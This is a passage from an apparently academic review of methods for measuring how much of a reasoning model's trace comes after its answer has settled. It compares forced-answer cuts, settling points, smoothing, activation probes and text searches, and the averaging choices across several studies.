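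$$\sum_{j=0}^{9} 0.75^j = \frac{1 - 0.75^{10}}{0.25} \approx 3.8$$

Its average redundancy ratio would be about 62 percent, although it always needed the whole trace to work out the answer. With 30 steps instead of ten, the ratio would be about 87 percent.

Real guesses aren't independent. Successive prefixes share most of their text, and a model that gives a wrong answer when forced after one step will often give the same answer after the next. If it never changed its guess, its chance of success would be only 25 percent. But dependence can also raise the chance. If a trace covers the four options in turn and the forced answer is always the option under discussion, one of the cuts is certain to give the correct answer.

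This objection is much weaker against Zhai and colleagues' results because GSM8K and MATH-500 aren't multiple-choice benchmarks, and a random number is rarely the answer to a competition problem. But many answers are small integers, and the problem often narrows the possibilities, so a model can guess much better than chance. If a model had an independent 2 percent chance of guessing correctly at each of 30 cuts, it would do so at least once in 45 percent of traces.

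Counting a question as solved at the first success noticeably inflates the score even with only two attempts. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna answer multiple-choice questions with the help of other models' unfinished traces. Luna got 56.5 percent right from the question alone. When it could also read the first 10 percent of a trace, its accuracy rose by 2.8 points, to 59.3 percent, because 10.2 percent of the answers changed from wrong to right and 7.4 percent from right to wrong. A rule that counts the first success would ignore the losses and count 66.7 percent of the questions as solved by that point.

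*ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) made far more attempts, forcing an answer from Qwen3-4B-Thinking at every sentence boundary and counting a problem as solved if any of those answers was correct. This is hindsight stopping, because choosing the right stopping point requires knowing the reference answer. On AIME, it recovered 61 percent of the model's failures. The paper treats these as cases where the model reached the correct answer and then lost it by overthinking.

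Some of them probably are, but the model could write up to 4,096 tokens after each cut, enough to continue working on the problem. Each cut therefore gave it another chance to find the answer, and a long AIME trace can have hundreds of sentences. A model with an independent 1 percent chance of success at each of 300 cuts would succeed at least once about 95 percent of the time. A fairer comparison would also give the model many full attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

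However, repeated guessing can't explain a median critical point of one step, because a model whose first forced answer is correct has made only one attempt.

### Answers that need no trace

A model that can answer after its opening step may not have needed even that step. The simplest control is to force an answer from an empty prefix, as Lanham and colleagues did. Zhai and colleagues begin at k = 1, so their results can't separate answers that depend on the opening step from answers the model could give from the question alone.

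Recent models can answer many questions with no trace. Wang and colleagues tested seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Average accuracy was 53.4 percent with no reasoning, 65.5 percent with a limit of 500 tokens and 76.9 percent after full traces. Carlon and colleagues found a similar pattern for Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro, where it scored 50.4 percent with no reasoning, 60.0 percent with up to 512 tokens and 76.6 percent with up to 8,192. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so random guessing would score about 10 percent, and most of the correct answers with no trace must come from what the model knows or can compute at once.

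Mathematics depends more on written working. Song and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking with no reasoning before its reply. Its accuracy fell only from 95.1 to 92.6 percent on GSM8K, but from 95.3 to 56.4 percent on MATH-500 and from 76.7 to 3.3 percent on AIME 2024. Even these figures are too high to serve as a baseline for forced answers, because the model could still show its working in a reply of up to 4,096 tokens. A fair baseline for Zhai and colleagues' table would use their answer cue and 64-token limit with no reasoning before the cue, which would take only one more forced answer for each model and problem.

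Two other results suggest that many of the earliest successes weren't luck. When QwQ-32B solved the same MATH-500 problem more than once, the redundancy ratio's standard deviation across those traces averaged only 0.026. Lucky guesses would succeed at scattered cuts and make the ratio vary more. GPT-4o-mini also often needed a longer prefix than the reasoning model did, as one would expect if the reasoning model already had part of the answer. Neither result shows whether the model could have answered before its opening step.

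A researcher who tests the empty prefix can report how many traces have a correct forced answer at step 0 and calculate the redundancy ratio only for the rest. The invented trace would be included in that calculation because its forced answer at step 0, 49, is wrong. This control excludes traces where the model had the answer from the start, but a lucky guess at step 2 would still count as the first correct forced answer.

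### Another problem's reasoning

An empty prefix differs from a real one in length as well as content. Researchers can keep the length and remove the relevant content by pairing a question with the reasoning from a different question. If the model still answers correctly, the answer must have come from somewhere other than the reasoning.

Carlon and colleagues did this on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, with prefixes of matching length. Accuracy was lower with another question's reasoning than with the original reasoning, by 17.8 points for Qwen3-14B and 18.1 points for gpt-oss-20b. Accuracy with prefixes of shuffled tokens or random tokens fell between the two.

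These results are good evidence that the content of the prefix matters, and that the extra tokens alone don't produce the correct answers. But another question's reasoning did worse than random tokens, probably because coherent reasoning about the wrong question misled the models. The 18-point difference therefore includes some harm from the wrong reasoning, and overstates how much the original prefixes helped.

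The comparison is also an average over many questions, so it can't show which correct answers in particular traces were lucky guesses. Researchers could make it more useful by testing each question with several unrelated traces. They could set aside the questions the model usually answers correctly anyway, and use its success rate on the others as a rough estimate of how often it guesses correctly. They could then use that estimate instead of 25 percent in the calculation for repeated guesses.

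### Requiring the answer to stay correct

The most effective control against repeated guessing is to require every later forced answer to be correct as well. In the earlier example, the model guesses among four options after each of nine steps and gets the answer from the tenth. Its average redundancy ratio was 62 percent under the first-success rule. With this requirement, the average falls to about 3 percent, because the model would need an unbroken run of lucky guesses just before the last step.

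In the invented trace, the requirement moves the point from step 2 to step 4 because the forced answer after step 3 is wrong. The share of steps after that point falls from 80 to 60 percent.

The requirement doesn't detect an answer that the model remembered or guessed at the start and never changed, so researchers still need to test the empty prefix. It also makes the measure sensitive to failures late in the trace. If the model made a formatting mistake in its forced answer after step 9, the point would move all the way to step 10, even though the model's reasoning hadn't changed.

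## The point after which the answer stops changing

Requiring the forced answers to stay correct still depends on the reference answer, so researchers can't apply this rule to a trace that ends with a wrong answer. Many of them compare the forced answers with the model's own final answer instead. The settling point is the earliest prefix from which every later forced answer equals the final answer. If $A_i$ is the forced answer after step $i$ of a trace with $n$ steps, and $A_n$ is the final answer, the settling point is

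$$s = \min\{i : A_i = A_{i+1} = \cdots = A_n\}$$

In the invented trace, the answer stops changing at step 4, as before, because the final answer is correct. If the model had overlooked the base 21 and ended with 49, its forced answers would still have settled on 49 at some step without ever becoming permanently correct.

The settling point is therefore evidence of when a model stopped changing its answer, not of when it found the right one. The difference is large on hard questions. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* tests a model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines. The model answered only 5.2 percent correctly, but its forced answer never changed on 39 percent. So on at least about 34 percent of the questions, it had a wrong answer before it wrote any reasoning and kept it to the end.

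### The last switch and brief flips

The paper forces an answer before the first sentence of a trace and again after every sentence. It then finds the last switch:

$$t^\star = \max\{i \in \{0, \ldots, n-1\} : A_i \neq A_{i+1}\}$$

Here $t^\star$ is the last step whose forced answer differs from the next step's, so the settling point is step $t^\star + 1$. If the answer never changes, $t^\star$ is −1 by convention, so the settling point is step 0.

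The forced answer in the invented trace switches three times: to 70 after step 2, back to 49 after step 3, and to 70 again after step 4. The last switch comes at step 4, again with 60 percent of the trace remaining.

The paper calls it a transient flip when the model leaves an answer and returns to it after at most three steps. The invented trace has two overlapping flips, because the 70 after step 2 interrupts a run of 49s, and the 49 after step 3 interrupts a run of 70s. Even a very short flip can move the settling point a long way. The formatting mistake imagined earlier, after step 9, would cut the share of the trace after the settling point from 60 percent to zero.

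The paper reduces this sensitivity with hold-for-k smoothing, which accepts a new answer only when the model has given it $k$ times in a row:

$$\tilde{A}_i = \begin{cases} A_i & \text{if } A_i = A_{i-1} = \cdots = A_{i-k+1} \\ \tilde{A}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $k = 2$, the smoothed answer in the invented trace stays at 49 through step 4, because the model has not yet given 70 twice in a row. It changes to 70 at step 5, with 50 percent of the trace remaining.

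Smoothing lowers the share here because it delays every lasting change by $k - 1$ steps. But it also removes brief flips, which raises the share when a flip comes after the last lasting change. The invented trace has no such flip, so only the delay affects the share. With the formatting mistake after step 9, smoothing would remove the stray answer and keep the switch at step 5, raising the share from zero to 50 percent.

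In the paper's data, removing late flips usually has the larger effect. Each step is a single sentence, so the delay adds few tokens. Traces on mathematics problems contain three to six flips on average.

The method can also delete a real correction. If a model corrects a mistake in the last sentence of the trace, the new answer appears too late to be repeated, and the smoothed record ends with the old one. Smoothing uses only past answers, so a program could apply it while the model is still writing. However, no one can tell which switch is the last until the trace is finished.

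### How often the answer changes on different tasks

The paper covers four kinds of task: answering MMLU-Pro questions cut from ten options to four, solving mathematics problems whose answer is a single token, writing a search query, and choosing one tool from a list. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, with shares of the trace in brackets.

| Task | Answer never changes | Switches per trace | Flips per trace | Tokens after last switch | The same, smoothed |
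|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 555 (36%) | 867 (43%) |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 7.2 | 3.4 | 847 (43%) | 1,193 (52%) |
| Search query | 53.5% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 148 (65%) | 107 (45%) |
| Tool selection | 97.7% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 647 (41%) | 856 (57%) |

The other models (three larger Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b at two effort settings) show the same broad pattern. The answer never changed in 50 to 68 percent of multiple-choice traces, 8 to 31 percent of numeric traces, and 87 to 99 percent of tool-selection traces.

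Smoothing raises the share on every task except search queries. Search-query traces average only about 230 tokens, so a delay of even one sentence is a large part of the trace. The switches are also less certain than on the other tasks, because the experimenters sampled each forced query at random and counted two queries as the same if their similarity score was at least 0.9. An apparent switch may only be different wording.

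The shares in the table must leave out the traces whose answer never changed. Everything in such a trace comes after the settling point, and these traces make up 98 percent of those for tool selection, so including them would bring that average close to 100 percent rather than 41. The 647 tokens in that row come from about 23 traces out of 1,000.

If the published shares are averages over traces, including the traces that contain no revision raises the share from 36 to about 73 percent for multiple choice and from 43 to about 54 percent for numeric answers, so multiple choice goes from having the smaller share to having the larger one. A developer who wants to know how much reasoning came after the answer had settled needs these larger figures, while someone studying how models revise their answers may want only the traces that contain a revision.

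The paper's headline figure of 760 tokens after the last change also depends on smoothing. The four smoothed figures for Qwen3-4B average 756, which is close to 760. Without smoothing, the average is about 549.

When gpt-oss-20b went from medium to high reasoning effort on multiple-choice questions, the average number of tokens after the last switch rose from 284 to 584, and their share of the trace rose from 36 to 47 percent.

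### Checking a long trace every 2,048 tokens

Forcing an answer after every sentence takes a lot of compute when a trace runs to tens of thousands of tokens. *Concise-9B* instead forces one every 2,048 tokens. It places the settling point at the first forced answer where that answer and all later ones match the final answer. If the last forced answer differs from the final one, or the trace is too short for any forced answers, the settling point is the end of the trace.

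Qwen3.5-9B was tested on two problem sets, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens per problem. The hard set has 1,276 problems from recent mathematics competitions, the harder part of MATH, and a collection of graduate-level questions. The second set has 2,275 problems and also covers logic and computer code. On the hard set, the average trace had 16,057 tokens, and 54 percent of all tokens came after the settling point. On the second set, the average trace had 10,729 tokens, and 64 percent of all tokens came after that point.

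The median settling point was 36 percent of the way through, so a typical trace had 64 percent of its length left. The share of tokens after that point is lower on the hard set because it pools all the tokens, which gives long traces more weight. The model hit the token limit on 213 of the hard problems. Those traces contained about a third of all the tokens, and only 36 percent of their tokens came after the settling point.

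Wrong answers also settled early. When Qwen3.5-9B finished with a wrong answer, 59 percent of the tokens came after the settling point on both sets, compared with 65 and 67 percent when it finished with a correct one. Because these shares are similar, a long stretch without a change is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

According to the paper, the wide spacing between checks makes these shares too small, if anything, because an answer can settle just after one check and the next comes 2,048 tokens later. Of the 3,551 traces, 402 had fewer than 3,072 tokens and so no forced answers, and their shares count as zero. The invented trace is also this short, so its share would be zero instead of 60 percent.

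But wide spacing can also make the shares too large. If the forced answer changes and changes back between two checks, the experimenter misses it, and the settling point looks earlier than it would with a check after every sentence. The *Concise-9B* shares are therefore cautious estimates if we ignore brief flips, but not necessarily if we count them.

### The first match and early wrong choices

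In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found that 41 to 52 percent of tokens come after the first forced answer that matches the final answer. They tested five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and science benchmarks. They don't require later forced answers to match as well, so by their measure the share in the invented trace would be 80 percent instead of 60.

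The first match can't come later than the settling point, so at most 41 to 52 percent of the tokens in those traces came after the settling point. That is less than the 54 and 64 percent for Qwen3.5-9B, although the models and problems are too different for a direct comparison. Min and colleagues say the models have already committed to the answer at the first match, but this is doubtful because, in their own data, the models often gave the same wrong answer three steps in a row and later corrected it.

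In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) mainly study how models settle on wrong answers. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason step by step about multiple-choice questions with pictures. For each question it got wrong, they scored every option with none of the reasoning, then with the first quarter, half, three quarters and all of it. In 33.8 percent of the errors, the model's final choice already ranked first by the midpoint and stayed first at every later check.

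The average scores change earlier. With no reasoning, the correct option scored 0.285 and the wrong one 0.268. After a quarter of the reasoning, the wrong option led 0.285 to 0.266, and it stayed ahead until the end. Pan and colleagues conclude that the model settles on the wrong option after the first quarter, but this doesn't hold for most individual errors, about two thirds of which settled only after the midpoint. The 0.02 lead in the average could come from a minority of traces in which the wrong option scored much higher early on.

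They also showed that a settled answer can still change without any new reasoning. As the model gave its final answer, they shifted some of its attention from the text to the relevant parts of the image, without changing the trace. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 points across six models and five benchmarks. A reported settling point therefore applies to the usual way of obtaining an answer from the trace, and another way might produce a different answer.

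### The largest rise in confidence

A forced answer reveals which answer is ahead, but not by how much. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, therefore measured confidence after every sentence, using traces from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. Their confidence $p_i$ is the probability of the most likely first token of the forced answer after step $i$. The commitment boundary is the step at which confidence rises most:

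$$i^\star = \underset{1 \le i \le n}{\arg\max}\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

They also use a threshold halfway between the confidence with no trace and the confidence after the full trace:

$$\tau = p_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_n - p_0)$$

A step below the threshold counts as having no guess. A step above it has a final guess if the forced answer matches the final answer and a mid-guess if it doesn't.

Suppose the model in the invented trace starts with a confidence of 0.30 and ends with 0.98, so the threshold is 0.64. Its confidence is 0.32 after step 1, 0.45 after step 2, 0.70 after step 3 and 0.90 after step 4. The answer 70 after step 2 is below the threshold, so it doesn't count as a guess. The answer 49 after step 3 is a mid-guess, and the answer from step 4 on is the final guess. Confidence rises most at step 3, by 0.25, when the model becomes confident in the wrong number.

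An appendix to the paper instead defines confidence as the probability of the first token of the final answer. With that definition, the boundary in the example moves to step 4, because the probability of 70 jumps from at most 0.30 to 0.90. In practice, the boundary seems to be close to the settling point. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, Scalena and colleagues found that nearly all the guesses after the boundary matched the final answer.

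In the same traces, the largest rise was 4.6 times the second largest (median over 3,119 traces). Scalena and colleagues infer that in most traces a single sentence takes the model from having no guess to its final answer.

However, a sudden rise in probability can occur without a single decisive sentence. If three sentences each multiply the odds of the final answer by 100, the odds could go from 1:1,000 to 1:10, 10:1 and 1,000:1. The probability would then rise from 0.1 percent to 9.1, 90.9 and 99.9 percent. The second rise is about nine times as large as either of the others, although all three sentences contributed equally to the odds. With many weaker sentences, the largest rises would be nearly equal, so the result is evidence against a very gradual build-up. It is weaker evidence that one sentence was responsible for most of the change in the odds.

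The choice of traces also makes a large rise more likely. Scalena and colleagues left out traces where the model was already correct with no reasoning, and traces where the full reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This suited their aim of studying reasoning that helped, but it removes most cases where the model has the right answer from the start, so the boundary's position shouldn't be read as an average over all problems.

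They also left out traces where a different forced answer began with the same token as the final answer. If the final answer is 49 and a forced answer is 420, both may start with the token 4, and confidence in 420 will look like confidence in 49. This problem affected about 9 percent of traces overall, but 57 percent for Gemma 4 on AIME 2025.

In the remaining traces, the boundary's position depended mostly on the model. Gemma 4 reached it after 13 to 23 percent of the tokens, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent.

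Smoothing that removes every short-lived answer probably removes some that aren't random noise. When gpt-oss-20b solved the same MATH-500 problem more than once, the sets of mid-guesses in two traces had a median overlap of 0.71, where 1 would mean identical sets. Random noise would be unlikely to produce the same wrong answers so often. Some mid-guesses may be partial results, like the 49 in the invented trace, or mistakes that the problem makes likely. A mid-guess can last longer than a transient flip, though, so the two groups aren't the same.

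### Reading the answer from inside the model

To force an answer, an experimenter has to interrupt the model, which may affect the result. A probe avoids the interruption. It is a small classifier that learns to predict something from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options a model would choose as its final answer. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad multiple-choice exam, and on GPQA Diamond. Simple probes that used the activations at one token did little better than chance. The successful probes combined activations from across a prefix of the trace, using learned weights for the tokens. They were trained on prefixes of random length so that they could predict the answer at any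 point in a trace.

They compared three ways of predicting the final choice from the same prefix:

- The probe reads the activations.
- The reasoning model gives a forced answer.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the text and reports which option the model has settled on, or declines if the text doesn't show one.

On MMLU-Redux, probes and forced answers predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the beginning of the trace, while the text reader reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning performative when a model is confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were not.

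The score compares how steeply the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose over the trace, and zero means that they improved at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond, while gpt-oss-120b scored 0.435 and 0.227. Forced answers gave similar results, which supports these scores because forced answers don't depend on a trained classifier.

These scores compare how fast the probe's and the text reader's accuracy rise, not how far apart they are. A probe that was 20 points more accurate than the text reader at every point in the trace would give a score of zero. Part of the early gap also arises because the probe must pick an option, while the text reader may decline. The result still shows that on easier questions the answer is often available inside the model before a reader can find it in the text.

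The answer is sometimes settled from the start of a trace, but an answer that is available early can still change. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe for DeepSeek-R1 started with at least 90 percent confidence in the final choice and never fell below that level. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the model went through all four options three times while the probe's prediction stayed the same. On a question about Python, however, the probe reached 90 percent confidence in one option before the model identified a difference between two versions of the language and changed its answer.

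Probes and forced answers can also disagree. In smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probes became more accurate over the trace while the forced answers hardly improved. Boppana and colleagues suggest that interrupting the trace to force an answer puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. If so, forced answers may make a small model's answer seem to settle later than it does, because the model already has the information but can't yet use it to reply immediately.

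Scalena and colleagues trained their probes to recognise the stage of the reasoning (no guess, a mid-guess or the final guess) instead of the answer. On new MATH-500 problems, the probe for gpt-oss-20b signalled a final guess before the boundary in 6 percent of traces, exactly at it in 27 percent, and somewhat late in most of the others. The probe learned from labels based on forced answers, so it may have copied their errors. Even so, its results suggest the activations contain some information about whether the current answer will last. A series of forced answers shows this only once the trace is complete.

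## Why the measures disagree

*Concise-9B* applies two of these measures to the same Qwen3.5-9B traces and gets very different results. On the hard problem set, 54 percent of the reasoning tokens were still to come when the model's forced answers settled, but only 8 percent were still to come when it first stated its final answer in the text without stating a different one later. On the second set, the figures were 64 and 10 percent.

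The text search looks for boxed expressions and for phrases such as "the answer is" or "option C is correct". Only half of the traces on the hard set, and 59 percent on the second set, contain a lasting statement of this kind before the end. The other traces add nothing to the share. Where there is such a statement, it comes late, with about 16 or 17 percent of the tokens after it if those traces are of average length.

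When forced to answer before stating a conclusion, the model already gave its final answer 76 percent of the time on the hard set and 86 percent on the second set. Most of the gap between the measures therefore arises because the model can give the answer before it states it as a conclusion.

### Two ways of searching the text

Chen and colleagues also searched the text, but they found that roughly half of each response came after the first correct answer. They counted any passage that contained an answer, even if the trace later gave a different one. Their rule puts the answer at step 7 of the invented trace, while a search for set phrases might find nothing until the last line.

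The two papers also count different text. Chen and colleagues counted the whole response, so a reply that repeats the solution adds to the text after the answer first appears, while *Concise-9B* counts only reasoning tokens. Chen and colleagues also tested older models on easier problems, and the responses were much shorter.

Neither paper applies the other's rule to its own traces, so it's impossible to say exactly how much each difference contributes. However, Luo and Chen tested a newer model, Qwen3-32B, on hard problems from AIME 2025. They accepted any standalone occurrence of the correct number, and 32 percent of the tokens came after the first one. The strictness of the rule therefore probably explains a large part of the gap.

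In *Concise-9B*, training the model to be concise cut the average number of tokens after the lasting statement from 1,176 to 437, and the number after the settling point from 7,506 to 3,692. The two measures agree that the training worked, but they give very different estimates of how much there was to cut.

### Who reads the prefix

A forced answer also depends on which model gives it. Zhai and colleagues repeated their measurements by giving the same prefixes to an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, and telling it to determine the answer from the partial reasoning alone. The table shows the results on MATH-500.

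| Model that wrote the trace | Steps after its own first correct forced answer | Steps after GPT-4o-mini's first correct answer | Traces where the model needed a shorter prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.0% | 58.2% | 48.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 91.0% | 60.2% | 81.9% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 61.3% | 52.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.9% | 31.0% | 95.8% |

The gap between the two readers ranges from 9 points for R1-Distill-7B to 60 for Qwen3, and the gaps on GSM8K fall within that range. The figures in the last column are less certain for these two models because they cover only 102 of R1-Distill-7B's 261 correct traces and 48 of Qwen3's 314.

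Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is especially good at extracting answers from text in its own style. That may be right, but Qwen3 may also be better than GPT-4o-mini at finishing a calculation without writing it down. The instructions also differed, because GPT-4o-mini had to rely on the partial reasoning, while the reasoning model was only given an answer box to fill and could use whatever it knew. Boppana and colleagues went further and let their text reader decline to answer, so that it would have less reason to solve the question itself.

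The model's own forced answers are the relevant measure for a developer who wants to stop it early, while the outside reader's result is more useful to someone who reads traces to check a model's behaviour. By the outside reader's measure, Qwen3 has the smallest share of post-answer steps in the table, instead of nearly the largest.

### Reasoning that moves into the reply

Koh and colleagues found that models often keep reasoning after an experimenter closes the trace. In *OS-Pruner*, Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can distort the results. They trained a small add-on to decide when a model should stop reasoning, then obtained the answer in two ways. In one, they began the reply with an open answer box that the model had to fill immediately. In the other, they did not restrict the reply.

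With the heaviest penalty on length, the average AIME trace of R1-Distill-7B shrank from 9,874 tokens to 3,601. But when the model could write freely after the trace, its average reply grew from 366 tokens to 5,220, so the combined length fell by only 14 percent. Accuracy was 44.2 percent with free replies and 33.0 percent with the box. An experimenter who allowed free replies would have credited the shortened traces with many answers that the model worked out in the reply.

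Models differ greatly in this respect. Under the same penalty, gpt-oss-20b's replies averaged only 126 tokens, and its accuracy was almost the same with free replies (51.0 percent) as with the box (50.5 percent).

The box can also cause the opposite error. After complete traces on MATH-500, R1-Distill-7B was right 91.8 percent of the time with free replies but 77.4 percent with the box. Ehab and colleagues found that many of these problems have answers that aren't numbers, and that the model often finishes working them out in its reply. For one problem about multiplying polynomials, the trace contains the method but not the product. The box didn't lower accuracy on AIME, where every answer is an integer.

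A trace like the one on polynomials may have no correct forced answer at any step, even though the model's reply is correct. Carlon and colleagues found that forced answers on finished traces nearly always matched the model's own answers, but they used multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. Their result doesn't apply to answers that take some work to write out.

### Copying an answer from the text

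Once an answer appears in the trace, a model can repeat it without using the reasoning that led to it. Garcia (2026) tested this in *The Last Word Often Wins* by taking worked solutions to GSM8K problems, keeping the correct steps but changing the last line to state a wrong answer, and then asking models for the answer.

When the last line contained a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B copied it on all 200 problems, although it scored 99 percent when that line was correct. The 3-billion-parameter version copied the wrong answer 63 percent of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter version only 1 percent. These are conventional models, but small reasoning models also copied the wrong answer, R1-Distill-7B in 98 percent of cases and Qwen3-8B in 73 percent.

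The position of the wrong answer mattered a great deal. In a separate test with milder wording, Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong answer 59 percent of the time when it was on the last line, but only 2 percent of the time when Garcia moved it to a header above the question. A forced answer comes directly after a prefix, so any answer in the prefix's last sentence is where models are most likely to copy it.

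If the model mentions a wrong answer in passing, the next forced answer may copy it, which makes the settling point later. Step 3 of the invented trace could be an example, since the model has just confirmed b = 49 and the forced answer is 49. After the model has written its final answer, copying can make the settling point earlier by keeping the forced answers constant, even if the model goes on to raise serious doubts.

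Copying also weakens one of the checks in *Concise-9B*. After the lasting statement, 95 to 98 percent of Qwen3.5-9B's forced answers matched the final answer, and *Concise-9B* cites this as evidence that such statements are reliable. But copying would produce much the same agreement, and so would the definition of a lasting statement, which excludes statements that the model later contradicts.

Copying can't explain correct forced answers that come before the answer appears in the text. Garcia found few of these. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote its own solutions to GSM8K problems, its forced answers were right 2 percent of the time after the first step and 27 percent after the third, compared with 56 percent for complete solutions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the corresponding figures were 2, 14 and 49 percent.

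Yet on the same benchmark, Zhai and colleagues found that the first step was enough in at least half of the correct traces from each of their reasoning models. The two studies' steps were not equivalent, and 49 percent is low for a 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems, so Garcia's procedure may have missed some correct answers. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to treat early answers as a general property of language models.

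An experimenter could separate copying from reasoning by deleting the stated answer from a prefix and forcing the answer again. Garcia did something similar by removing the last line from complete solutions. Qwen2.5-3B still answered 58 percent of 200 problems correctly, compared with 6 percent from the question alone. The model could use the steps, but it often didn't when it could copy an answer.

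### Cues and checkpoints

Whether a measure detects an answer can depend on how the question is worded. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) used a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Jo selected 16 cases in which the other model had recommended walking rather than driving, and took the activations from the point where the recommendation appeared in the text. Given the same activations, the trained model answered correctly in 2 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 11 when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?"

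This result came from reading activations rather than forcing an answer, but the same caution applies, because the information may be there even when a cue fails to produce an answer. A good test of a cue is to try it where the answer is already known, such as at the end of a finished trace.

The results also depend on how a measure treats brief changes in the answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reports that Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed on 32 percent of queries. The unsmoothed results for the four tasks average 43 percent, so the lower figure probably excludes answers that changed only briefly.

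Wide spacing between forced answers can also distort a comparison between two models. *Concise-9B* counts the share as zero for any trace too short to be checked, which applies to 402 traces from Qwen3.5-9B and 822 from the concise model. By this measure, 86 percent of the tokens that training saved came from after the settling point. The figure rises to 93 percent on problems where both models finished and wrote at least 4,096 reasoning tokens.

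### Token limits

Limiting a trace's length can remove the answers a researcher wants to study. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model usually recommended walking.

In the first run, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model seemed to do better when it reasoned first. It recommended walking in 45 to 95 percent of attempts, depending on the system prompt. But 35 of the attempts with reasoning contained no recommendation, and Jo read them and found that 31 had hit the limit mid-reasoning. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model recommended walking in 85 to 100 percent of attempts, and most of the apparent benefit of reasoning disappeared.

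The effect of a token limit on the measured position of an answer depends on what happens to the unfinished traces. If the invented trace had stopped at 800 tokens, the share of the trace after the first written correct answer would fall from 30 to 12.5 percent, and the share after the settling point would fall from 60 to 50 percent. If it had stopped at 300 tokens, the last forced answer would be 49, and the model would appear to have settled on a wrong answer at the very end.

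*Concise-9B* keeps unfinished traces and counts the answer forced at the token limit as final. When the 213 unfinished traces on the hard set continued to as many as 80,000 tokens, the number of problems solved rose by 32, so at least 32 of the forced answers were not the ones the model eventually reached.

Zhai and colleagues instead kept only correct traces, which excluded about a quarter of all traces and a larger share of the long ones. Among the longest tenth of DeepSeek-R1's traces on MATH-500, 44 percent were correct, compared with 93 percent in the tenths where it was most accurate. If the answer tends to come late in long, difficult traces, excluding many of them makes the average share of a trace that follows the answer too large.

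### Averages and exclusions

Papers also disagree about how to count a trace that never yields the correct answer. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses forced answers to label every step after the first correct answer as performative. If no forced answer is correct, it sets the share of performative steps to zero. Chen and colleagues also give a failed response a score of zero, but their score measures the part of the response before the answer, so zero means complete waste in their paper and no waste in *Drop the Act*.

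Such choices add to the difference between averaging the shares and pooling the tokens. The invented trace has 800 of its 1,000 tokens after the first correct forced answer, and a second invented trace has 1,800 of its 9,000 tokens after that point. A third has 10,000 tokens and never yields a correct answer, and here its share counts as zero.

| Traces included | Average of the shares | Share of all tokens |
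|---|---|---|
| The two with a correct forced answer | 50% | 26% |
| All three | 33% | 13% |

All four percentages correctly describe the same data, and a paper could report any of them as the share of reasoning that comes after the answer.

The measures also disagree in Zhai and colleagues' comparison of readers. On MATH-500, the average share of steps after the answer is 10.8 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that DeepSeek-R1 needs less of the trace. But it needed an average of 1.9 more steps than GPT-4o-mini. A few long traces where DeepSeek-R1 needed many more steps could explain this, because they can greatly raise its average number of steps, while every trace counts equally in the average share.

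By contrast, counting words instead of steps made little difference in their data, probably because they merge very short pieces. This may not hold for a study that counts every line as a step.

Even for the same set of problems, the result depends on which correct responses are measured. Chen and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview answer each problem in a training set ten times and discarded the wrong answers. On average, 30 percent of the tokens came after the first correct answer in the shortest correct response to each problem, compared with 54 percent in the longest.

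### What to report with a percentage

A reader can interpret a share only if the study explains how it defined the point, which traces it included and how it averaged them. For forced answers, the reader also needs to know which model answered, with what cue and length limit, and how far apart the cuts were. The 54 percent for Qwen3.5-9B might then read as follows:

On 1,276 hard problems, with one trace per problem and a limit of about 32,000 tokens, 54 percent of all reasoning tokens came after the settling point. The model itself had to answer every 2,048 tokens by completing a box after the words "The final answer is". The total includes traces with wrong answers and 213 traces that reached the limit.

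This statement is much longer than "54 percent of the reasoning comes after the answer", but it lets a reader see which other results are comparable. It still lacks an empty-prefix baseline, because the first forced answer comes only after 2,048 tokens.

Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by publishing, for each trace, the forced answer at every cut, the number of tokens up to that cut, and whether the trace finished. Anyone could then recalculate the share with a different average, a stricter rule for settling, or a different treatment of failures, without running the model again.

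## How the share after the answer varies with difficulty

Most of the evidence suggests that a smaller share of the trace comes after the answer when the problem is harder. The percentages vary so much between measures that the safest comparisons are within a single study that uses the same measure for easy and hard problems.

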